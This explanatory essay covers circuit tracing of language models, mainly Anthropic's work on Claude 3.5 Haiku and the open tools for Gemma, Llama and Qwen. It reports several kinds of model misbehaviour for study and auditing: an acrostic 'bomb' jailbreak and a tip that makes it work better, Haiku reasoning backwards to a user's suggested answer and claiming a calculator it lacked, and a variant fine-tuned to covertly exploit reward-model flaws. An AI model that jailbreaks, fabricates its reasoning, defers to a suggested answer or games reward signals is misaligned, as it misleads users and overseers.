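# Prospects for circuit tracing of frontier-scale production language models

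## From a language model to an attribution graph

Circuit tracing is a method for finding out how a language model arrives at a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain the internal computation of neural networks in terms a person can follow. A researcher gives the model a prompt, picks the word the model produces next, and gets a graph of intermediate steps leading from the prompt to that word.

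Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it may have seen so many similar sentences in training that it goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Both routes give the same answer, so nobody can tell from the output alone which one the model used. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to tell them apart by examining the model's computation between the prompt and the answer.

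Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the technique and tests it mostly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both papers call Haiku a frontier model, and the second also calls it Anthropic's "lightweight production model".

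Haiku can defensibly be called both a production model and a frontier model. A production model is one that its developer offers to users, while a frontier model is at or near the best that any developer has at the time. Haiku was certainly in production, but it was the light member of its family, not the most capable, so it counts as frontier only in a generous sense. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode, later used "then-frontier". The Haiku work is good evidence that the method runs on a commercial system, and weaker evidence that it runs on the largest ones. Anthropic ran the method on one of its largest models, Claude Opus 4.6, in 2026.

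### Inside a transformer

Claude and nearly all of its competitors are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the list at each position and adds the result back into it. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, a late layer can use an early layer's output directly. At the end, the model converts the list at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. In the Dallas prompt, the last position is the word "is", and "Austin" gets the highest score there.

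Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions according to a pattern it computes, which sets how much each position draws on each earlier one. The second, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers at that position, applies a simple nonlinear function and writes a result back. So in the Dallas prompt, attention has to carry information about Dallas forward to "is", and the MLPs have to turn it into information about Texas or Austin.

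A language model usually has no single neuron for a concept such as Texas that a researcher could check for activity. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The likely reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who describe the open-source library *circuit-tracer*, add that neurons often have non-zero values, so it is hard even to say when one is firing.

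### Training a readable substitute

To get around this, researchers train a second network, called a dictionary, whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. The dictionary has many more features than the model has neurons, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given token. A feature that is active on few inputs often corresponds to something recognisable, such as Texas or the end of a plural noun phrase.

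A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the most common kind of dictionary, reconstructs the model's activations at a single point, so it shows which concepts are present there but not how the model got from one to the next. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the transcoder's features approximate the computation itself. Ameisen and colleagues used a variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

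In symbols, let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ the output of that layer's MLP. The encoder computes the activations of the layer's features:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ belongs to one feature and gives the direction in the residual stream to which that feature responds. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and passes larger values through unchanged. The decoder then reconstructs each MLP output from the features of that layer and all earlier layers:

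$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The reconstruction of layer 10, for instance, is a sum of contributions from features in layers 1 to 10, and a feature in layer 3 has a separate decoder vector for each layer from 3 upwards. Training minimises the sum of two losses. One measures how far the reconstructions are from the real MLP outputs:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

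The other penalises activity:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researcher picks. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off near one, so the penalty roughly counts active features and increases little when an already active feature gets stronger. The penalty includes the decoder norm because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the activations and enlarging the decoder vectors to match, without switching any feature off.

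Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and makes the result easier to read, but worsens the reconstruction. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%.

CLT features write to many layers because models often amplify the same information layer after layer. Per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, represent this as a chain of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven in the per-layer graph made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. On an analogy prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The shorter graph is easier to read, but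 it may misrepresent the model's computation. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other in turn, and if the model does this, the CLT graph doesn't show it.

### From the dictionary to a graph of one prompt

Once a CLT is trained, a researcher can replace the model's MLPs with the CLT's reconstructions and leave attention unchanged. The result, called the replacement model, is only a rough copy of the original, because small errors at one layer compound in later layers and give the CLT inputs unlike those it saw in training. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the two models agreed on the most likely next token, and their largest CLT for the 18-layer model reached 50%. To leave out uninteresting cases, they counted only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Others who cite the figure tend to omit this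 filter. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of the field, reports it simply as a share of prompts from the Pile, a public text collection.

A copy that matches the original model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues construct a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values. They then replace the MLPs with CLT features and fix the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators, which rescale the residual stream, at their recorded values. Finally, at every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction.

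The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original on that prompt, because the error terms supply whatever the dictionary misses. This holds however bad the dictionary is, so the exact match is not evidence that the features are good. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

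What the construction does buy is linearity. With attention patterns and normalisation frozen, nothing nonlinear remains between one feature and the next except each feature's own threshold. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is then a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two features, which one gets from

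$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The formula takes what the source writes at each layer, carries it forward through the residual stream and the frozen attention (the matrix $J$), and measures how well it lines up with the direction the target responds to. Because $J$ contains this prompt's attention patterns, the weight applies only to this prompt.

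The edges into a feature add up to its total input before thresholding. In a made-up example, a Texas feature has activation 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 onto a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so the edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a feature for capital cities contributes 3 and an error term contributes −1, the Austin feature's total input is 4, and the feature is active if 4 is above its threshold.

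The attribution graph is the collection of all these edges. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there. Software computes the graph with one backward pass through the model for each target node. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) trace open models of the Qwen-3 family, starting from the fewest output tokens that make up 95% of the probability, or from the top ten if that is fewer. They then work back through at most 7,500 of the most influential features.

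### Pruning, and what the Dallas graph contains

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to throw most of them away. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of all edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $N$. Its square $N^2$ gives the strength of all two-step paths between nodes, $N^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on, and the total is

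$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

$B$ gives each node's total influence on the output through all paths. The researchers keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of this influence, then the edges that account for 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. They acknowledge that both thresholds are arbitrary. This pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold. For a prompt asking for the acronym of an invented security group, a 95% node threshold left 236 nodes, while the default 80% left 55.

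Researchers compare graphs using two scores computed from the same matrix. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a paper on a newer way of training CLTs, defines the completeness score as the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by the node's importance. It defines the replacement score as the share of the influence from prompt to output that passes through no error nodes. The replacement score can be much lower, because a single error node excludes the whole path. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", to which the answer is "telephone", CLT and per-layer graphs had nearly equal completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the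 origin of the refusal.

A researcher still has to interpret the pruned graph. They read texts that strongly activate each feature, label it, and group features that play the same role in the prompt into a supernode. The labels are rough. For example, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with the question.

After this sorting, the Dallas graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a clear main route. "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, which are the intermediate step. The word "capital" feeds features that promote the names of capital cities in general, which Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both feed "say Austin" features, which raise the score of "Austin". The graph also has direct positive edges from the Dallas features to the Austin ones, which is the shortcut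 that a memorised sentence would produce. Haiku apparently uses both routes at once, and Lindsey and colleagues report parallel routes like these on almost every prompt they investigated.

### Testing the graph by perturbation

All of this describes the local replacement model, and Haiku itself may work differently. To test whether the graph also holds for Haiku, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model, or inject one that was absent, and check whether the effects match the graph.

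When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with California features from the same prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

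Some of these tests provide stronger evidence than others. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same weights used to build the graph, so the drop in Texas activation after suppressing Dallas was close to guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this. The effects further downstream and, above all, the change in the model's output are more informative. The Sacramento swap is the strongest evidence, because we would not expect a model relying only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin to produce the capital of California.

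The swap needs large interventions, though. Hanna and colleagues repeated it on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, which originally gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441. After they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value in layers 16 to 21, "Sacramento" had a probability of 0.303 and "Austin" 0.087. Ameisen and colleagues describe their own choice of such factors as ad hoc, and suspect that large ones are necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

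Measurements over many features are less encouraging than the chosen examples. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually removing the first feature, which makes the graph a decent guide to where to look. Perturbing the local replacement model and the real model in the same way produced changes that pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the agreement decayed over further layers. The largest dictionaries were slightly less faithful, which is a concern because the method relies on larger dictionaries for larger models.

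### What frozen attention leaves out

In the Dallas prompt, attention carried information from the earlier words to "is". The graph shows what information arrived, but not why attention at "is" drew on the position of "Dallas" rather than some other word, because the researchers fixed the attention patterns before computing any edges. The perturbation tests cannot reveal why either, since they also keep the patterns fixed.

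The graph's failure to explain how attention picks out earlier words hardly matters in the Dallas example, but Ameisen and colleagues concede that in other cases it can make their graphs "essentially useless". One of their examples is the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The model is known to find the right word by attending to whatever followed "Aunt" last time, but the graph shows only that "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally". Similarly, when Haiku picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to a feature for tokens following "(B)" and doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

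Anthropic researchers have since proposed an extension that accounts for attention, but nobody had reproduced it on open models when the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues appeared. Even with better handling of attention, the review notes, each graph would still be an "execution trace" of one prompt. It can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but not directly how the model stores state capitals in general.

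### Three separate costs

The method has three costs, and they behave so differently that lumping them together makes its prospects hard to judge.

Each model needs its own dictionary, which is trained once and then used for all of that model's graphs. Ameisen and colleagues call the computation this training takes significant, and estimate 3,844 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The computation rises steeply with the size of the model, since a deeper model needs more decoder vectors per feature and a more capable one probably needs more features.

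Each prompt needs its own graph, and the time to compute it grows with the number of active features, and so with the length of the prompt. For a single short prompt, Hanna and Ameisen report seconds on the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two on the 14-billion-parameter one. The time adds up when collecting statistics over many prompts, and *Cross-Layer TopK* treats 100 prompts as a substantial evaluation.

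A researcher has to interpret each attribution graph by hand. In its announcement of the 2025 papers, Anthropic estimated that this takes a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. Cheaper computing does not reduce that time. The reasoning that current models write out before answering can run to thousands of words, and Anthropic wrote that tracing circuits at that length would require improving both the method and how people make sense of its output, possibly with help from AI.

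## The case for tracing production models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's dictionaries fitted its 18-layer research model fairly well. It then trained larger ones for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which customers were using at the time. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the two papers, developers do not understand how their models do most of what they do, and finding out would help them check that the models are "doing what we intend them to". On this view, developers should trace the models they ship, because a smaller model may not do the things that need checking.

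### Why the model has to be the one customers use

The 18-layer model was only pretrained, so it learned only to predict ordinary text. Haiku was then fine-tuned, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests. Much of what a developer would want to check, such as how the model decides to refuse, comes from fine-tuning, so the dictionary has to cover what the model learned there too. When Lindsey and colleagues trained dictionaries on pretraining text alone, they got very few features related to refusal.

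Production models are worth tracing for their capability as well as their fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that 20 of the 27 features in the main language-independent groups were active in all three cases. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time, although they had to set the new features to six times their normal strength. Over a larger set of translated paragraphs, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. A researcher who studied only the smaller model would have underestimated how much of Haiku's computation is common to different languages.

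Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 18-layer model add two-digit numbers with similar families of features. The 18-layer model's features are less precise, and it gets 98.6% of the sums right, compared with Haiku's 100%. The case for tracing production models is therefore stronger for refusals and other products of fine-tuning than for basic skills.

Only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, can trace Haiku, because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. Training a dictionary requires recording the model's activations at every layer over billions of tokens, and drawing a graph requires running backward passes through the model. Customers who use Claude through an app or a programming interface get only text. Anthropic also has the fine-tuning data, some of which it used to train the Haiku dictionaries.

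### Spreading the training cost

Ameisen and colleagues justify the resources needed to train a cross-layer transcoder by noting that researchers can reuse it for every circuit they later trace. Lindsey and colleagues compare this with guessing and probing. Without a feature dictionary such as a transcoder, a researcher has to think of a mechanism, collect examples, and train a simple classifier (a probe) on the model's activations, then repeat this work for each new guess. With a dictionary, the researcher doesn't have to guess the mechanism first.

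Lindsey and colleagues expect guessing a model's mechanisms to get harder as models become more capable, which would make the upfront effort more worthwhile for larger models. They also think their graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed. They call this judgement subjective, and they did not write down their guesses in advance or run a blind comparison.

Reusing a dictionary saves training within one model. Lindsey and colleagues used a single dictionary of 30 million features to study Haiku's poetry, arithmetic, medical reasoning, refusals and more. However, they trained another, with 10 million features, to study a specially fine-tuned variant of Haiku. Haiku had been on the market for five months when the papers came out, and Anthropic has since trained a new dictionary for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that releases several models a year would have to train a new dictionary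 for each one or choose which ones to trace, so the amortisation argument works best for a model that stays in use for a long time and that researchers have many questions about.

### How good the dictionaries were

Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes for each model. The table gives the range of sizes and the results for the largest.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
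| --- | --- | --- |
| Total features, smallest to largest dictionary | 300,000 to 10 million | 300,000 to 30 million |
| Training data | Pretraining text | Pretraining and fine-tuning text |
| Training tokens, largest dictionary | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Average active features per token (L0) | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | About 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's dictionary has three times as many features as the other model's but leaves nearly twice the error. It also uses almost three times as many features on each token, which should make reconstruction easier. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but the Haiku graphs probably leave out more of the computation than the error rates alone indicate.

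Larger dictionaries reduced the error on both models. On the 18-layer model, the number of active features stayed about the same as the dictionary grew. On Haiku it fell because Ameisen and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty along with the dictionary size; without the higher penalty, it rose. They aimed for an L0 (the number of active features) in the low hundreds because early trials suggested that this gave readable graphs.

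A larger dictionary captures more of the model but splits it into narrower features, which a person then has to group by hand. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led them to hypothesize that Haiku picks candidate rhymes before it starts writing the line. On the line break, before the second line had begun, features for the sound of "it" fed features for "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only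 at the end.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, trying each token position in turn. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", a word in the middle of the line, the "rabbit" features contributed to features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead.

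They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems and let Haiku write the whole second line. The line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with the "green" feature injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

If a researcher forced the word "green" on a model at the last moment, I would expect even a model that only improvises to end some lines on it, but I would not expect that model to build a sensible line towards "green" from an injection at the line break. That makes planning in poems one of the better-supported findings. How often Haiku plans is less clear, because the researchers found planned-word features in only about half the poems they looked at. They can't tell whether Haiku did not plan the others or the dictionary had no features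 for the planned words.

### Known and unknown names

When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball", but when asked about Michael Batkin, it apologises and replies that it has no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why the two responses differ, since a text predictor naturally guesses. Haiku itself guesses pickleball when it gets the Batkin sentence as plain text, outside a conversation.

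In the Batkin graph, a group of "can't answer" features pushed the model towards the apology. These features received direct input from features that are active in nearly any conversation with the Assistant, the character Haiku plays. The researchers inferred that Haiku declines by default, and that features for familiar people or answerable questions switch this default off. Consistent with this, the "can't answer" features in the Jordan graph were weak or inactive, and "known answer" and "known entity" features inhibited them.

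When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited those features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes gave answers that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The tests that worked needed strengths well above the features' natural levels, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

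The same circuit may explain a mistake that Haiku makes without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. The familiar name therefore seems to have caused the error by suppressing a refusal.

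This case also depended on a good choice of prompts. Attribution graphs include only active features by default, so a graph of the Jordan prompt alone would not have shown the suppressed "can't answer" features. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt with a familiar name to one with an unfamiliar name.

### Refusals and a jailbreak

Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, but it will write one for either product alone. Lindsey and colleagues traced this refusal and then looked for the same structure beyond that prompt. They started from a general "harmful request" feature and used the dictionary's weights to find the features that tend to feed into it. Many of these represented specific kinds of harm, such as hacking backdoors, and were active mostly in ordinary pretraining text. They also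 drew graphs for 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" hypothesizes that Haiku learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connects these to a general "harmful request" feature, which leads to refusal. The paper describes its evidence, which consists of the connections between features, as suggestive. The researchers did not follow the features through fine-tuning to see these connections form.

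They had more direct evidence about a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. The user gives four words whose initials spell "bomb" and asks the model to put the initials together and explain how to make one. Haiku writes the word, starts to answer, and refuses only when it begins its second sentence.

In the graph, each initial contributed to the output separately, and the researchers found no feature for the whole word before Haiku wrote it. This suggests that Haiku did not decode the word and then choose to go along. After Haiku wrote the word, features for bombs were active, but they did not combine with the request to make something, so the "harmful request" features stayed weak. The researchers tested this by activating a "make a bomb" feature at ten times its natural strength on the word as soon as Haiku had written it. The "harmful request" features became active,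 and Haiku could refuse immediately. Activating general features for the word "bomb" raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%.

The late refusal was harder to explain. The graph pointed to "new sentence" features, as if Haiku had to reach a full stop before it could change course. When the researchers set these features to zero and kept attention frozen, Haiku mostly refused directly instead of beginning with "However". When they let attention respond to the change, Haiku kept complying. These features therefore act mainly through attention, which the graph leaves out. The idea still led to the correct prediction that asking the real model not to use punctuation would make the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

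### Reasoning that does not match the computation

Haiku often explains its reasoning, and a developer might hope to rely on those explanations. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. That explanation was plausible but did not match the graph, in which one path produced a rough total near 92, another produced the final digit 5, and the two combined to give 95.

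The more worrying example involves the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't compute directly. The prompt asked Haiku to multiply this cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku's written calculation gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the 5 Haiku was about to multiply by, which led to the hypothesis that Haiku had worked backwards from the suggested answer.

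The researchers inhibited the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", and each time Haiku's answer moved away from 0.8. They also changed the user's suggested answer, which requires no access to the model's internals, and Haiku's written reasoning arrived at whatever the user had suggested. On a comparison problem it could solve, involving the square root of 0.64, Haiku reached the correct answer regardless of the suggestion.

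The prompting test strongly supports the graph, but it also shows that a researcher who already suspected this behaviour could have found it without a dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they had a clear guess beforehand and that the example is artificial. They could not explain why Haiku attended to the hint, because the graph doesn't account for attention. When the prompt had no hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers saw no calculation in the graph, but they could not rule one out because the graphs miss so much.

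### A model with a hidden goal

The hidden-goal study comes closest to an audit. Marks and colleagues had fine-tuned a variant of Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing a list of such flaws, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of the flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also exploited listed flaws it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests a general aim of scoring well with reward models.

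Lindsey and colleagues trained their dictionary for this variant only on pretraining data, which included the invented documents but no examples of the behaviour. They found a feature for the reward-model flaws that, in ordinary text, was active almost only where the text discussed them. The feature was active in all 100 short questions and statements they laid out as a conversation with the Assistant, but in only one when they kept the wording and removed the conversation format. They hypothesised that fine-tuning had tied the flaws to the Assistant character, so that the model represented them in every conversation and acted on them when it had the chance.

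They tested this on three behaviours:

- Asked for a short poem, the model often added an extra verse about writing the poem. Inhibiting the flaw-related features cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.
- After a list of law schools, the model went on to urge the user to call 911 in 42% of 50 samples and to vote in 56%. With the features inhibited, the rates were 6% and 0%.
- Asked for the best ingredient for soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features changed this to "vegetables", although in the graph most of the push towards chocolate came from other features that respond to recipes in general.

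In the soup example, fine-tuning had trained the model directly to add chocolate, and had apparently built a separate habit that the hidden goal only partly explains. An auditor who stopped after finding the goal would have missed most of the cause.

This was also an easy case in some respects. The researchers knew the goal, and the training data contained documents describing it, so a dictionary trained on that data was likely to learn a matching feature. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the method would find subtler goals that no document describes.

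### How far to trust the replacement

The obvious objection is that all these graphs describe a substitute for the model, and the substitute is not very good. The 50% agreement on harder tokens was for the 18-layer model. Haiku's dictionary reconstructs its model less well, so we can't assume it would reach even 50%.

The local replacement model's error terms avoid this problem, but only when the model is not perturbed. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed it and the 18-layer model in the same way, the normalised squared error was about 0.4 after one layer. Over further layers, the sizes of the effects became inaccurate much faster than their directions, and larger dictionaries predicted size less accurately. They suspect this is because the real model rescales its residual stream after a change, whereas the local replacement keeps that scaling frozen. Per-layer transcoders started with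 a lower error, but in the largest dictionaries their errors grew slightly faster.

If errors grow with each layer, long chains of influence in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones. Ameisen and colleagues accept this and note that it seems at odds with how well their chosen interventions worked. They use graphs to generate hypotheses, which they then test on the real model, so a graph only has to be a better guide than the alternatives. Across 20 prompts, a feature's total influence in the graph predicted how much removing it would affect the model's output better than its direct connection to the output did, and both were better predictors than how active the feature was.

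Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. Ameisen and colleagues admit that the tests are still coarse. They usually perturb a whole group of features at once, try several layers, and report the layer with the largest effect, which makes it easier for a hypothesis to pass.

Lindsey and colleagues also argue that we should judge a method like this by its discoveries, as we would a microscope, and they describe their case studies as existence proofs. I think this argument works well for claims about what Haiku can do. One well-tested poem is enough to establish that the model sometimes plans ahead, even though the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The argument is much weaker for a developer who wants to know whether a model has a hidden goal,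 because the developer needs to know how often the method misses one. Lindsey and colleagues agree that the chance of missing something important is currently very significant, and that finding no problem would be only slight evidence that a model is safe.

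## The case for working on small open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the Haiku experiments. Outside researchers can study the published graphs, but they cannot train a different dictionary on Haiku or measure how often the method misses a mechanism. They can do both on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

The strongest argument for working on small open models is that outsiders are most useful there, even if production models matter more. A university group is unlikely ever to know Claude as well as Anthropic does. But on a model with a few billion parameters, it can publish work that others can repeat, compare its graphs with mechanisms researchers already understand, and run control experiments that would cost too much on a large model. The argument also assumes that flaws in the method found on small models will appear on large ones, and the evidence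 for that is mixed.

### What outsiders can trace

Anthropic's fellowship programme and Decode Research, which runs the website Neuronpedia, built the first public tools. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the company released them so that anyone could build on its research. The main tool, the circuit-tracer library, handles the graph, pruning, labelling and perturbation tests.

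Older open software for finding feature circuits needed a dataset of examples and a measure of performance, and its developers had used it only on models of up to 2 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit-tracer library on models of up to 14 billion. A model's transcoders often take up much more memory than the model, so the library loads most of their weights from disk only when needed. Tracing the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 takes about 15 GB of graphics memory, which Google's Colab service provides free.

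The library does not train dictionaries, so its users can trace only models that already have a published one. Google is the biggest supplier. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, covers the open Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. DeepMind believes it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

The *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists cross-layer transcoders only for the 270-million and 1-billion models. The larger models have per-layer transcoders on every layer. The announcement could suggest that every size has cross-layer transcoders, because it mentions them among the tools and promises a "full suite" for the whole family. Google's download page for the 4-billion model also describes a folder of cross-layer transcoders, although the same page confirms that only the two smallest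 models have them.

The table combines the paper's list with the dictionaries that Hanna and colleagues list for version 0.5.0 of circuit-tracer.

| Model family | Parameters | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12 and 27 billion | Yes | None listed |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Yes | Yes |
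| Qwen-3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Yes | None listed |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | None listed | Yes |

Anyone who wants to trace the largest Gemma 3 model has to accept the longer, more repetitive graphs that per-layer transcoders produce. On one example prompt for the 1-billion-parameter model, McDougall and colleagues found that the cross-layer transcoder graph needed fewer features to account for the same share of influence.

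Gemma Scope 2 also includes weakly causal crosscoders for every model size. Each crosscoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and reconstructs it at that layer and later ones. Anthropic used this kind of dictionary for its later graphs of Claude Opus 4.6, but Google's version covers only four layers of each model, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. Researchers can use it to see how a concept persists between those layers, but not to follow a whole computation from prompt to answer.

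Every dictionary in the release has a version for the chat-tuned model. McDougall and colleagues started from the dictionary for the pretrained model and continued training it on public collections of user prompts and Gemma's own replies. This weakens the argument that researchers should trace production models because behaviour such as refusal comes from fine-tuning. Outsiders can study fine-tuning in Gemma too, though not the particular fine-tuning that Anthropic or OpenAI gives its products.

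### Training a dictionary without a company

Researchers who want a dictionary that nobody has published need training code, and companies such as Anthropic keep their code private. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open library meant to supply it.

The library records and compresses the model's activations, splits the dictionary across several processors, and trains it. It then collects the texts that activate each feature and can use a language model to label the features. Finally, it passes the dictionary to circuit-tracer, which computes graphs that the user explores in an interface that researchers can modify.

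Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on one server with eight GPUs. The transcoder has about a million features, 65,536 in each of 16 layers, compared with 30 million in the largest Haiku dictionary. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 across GPT-2 and Llama.

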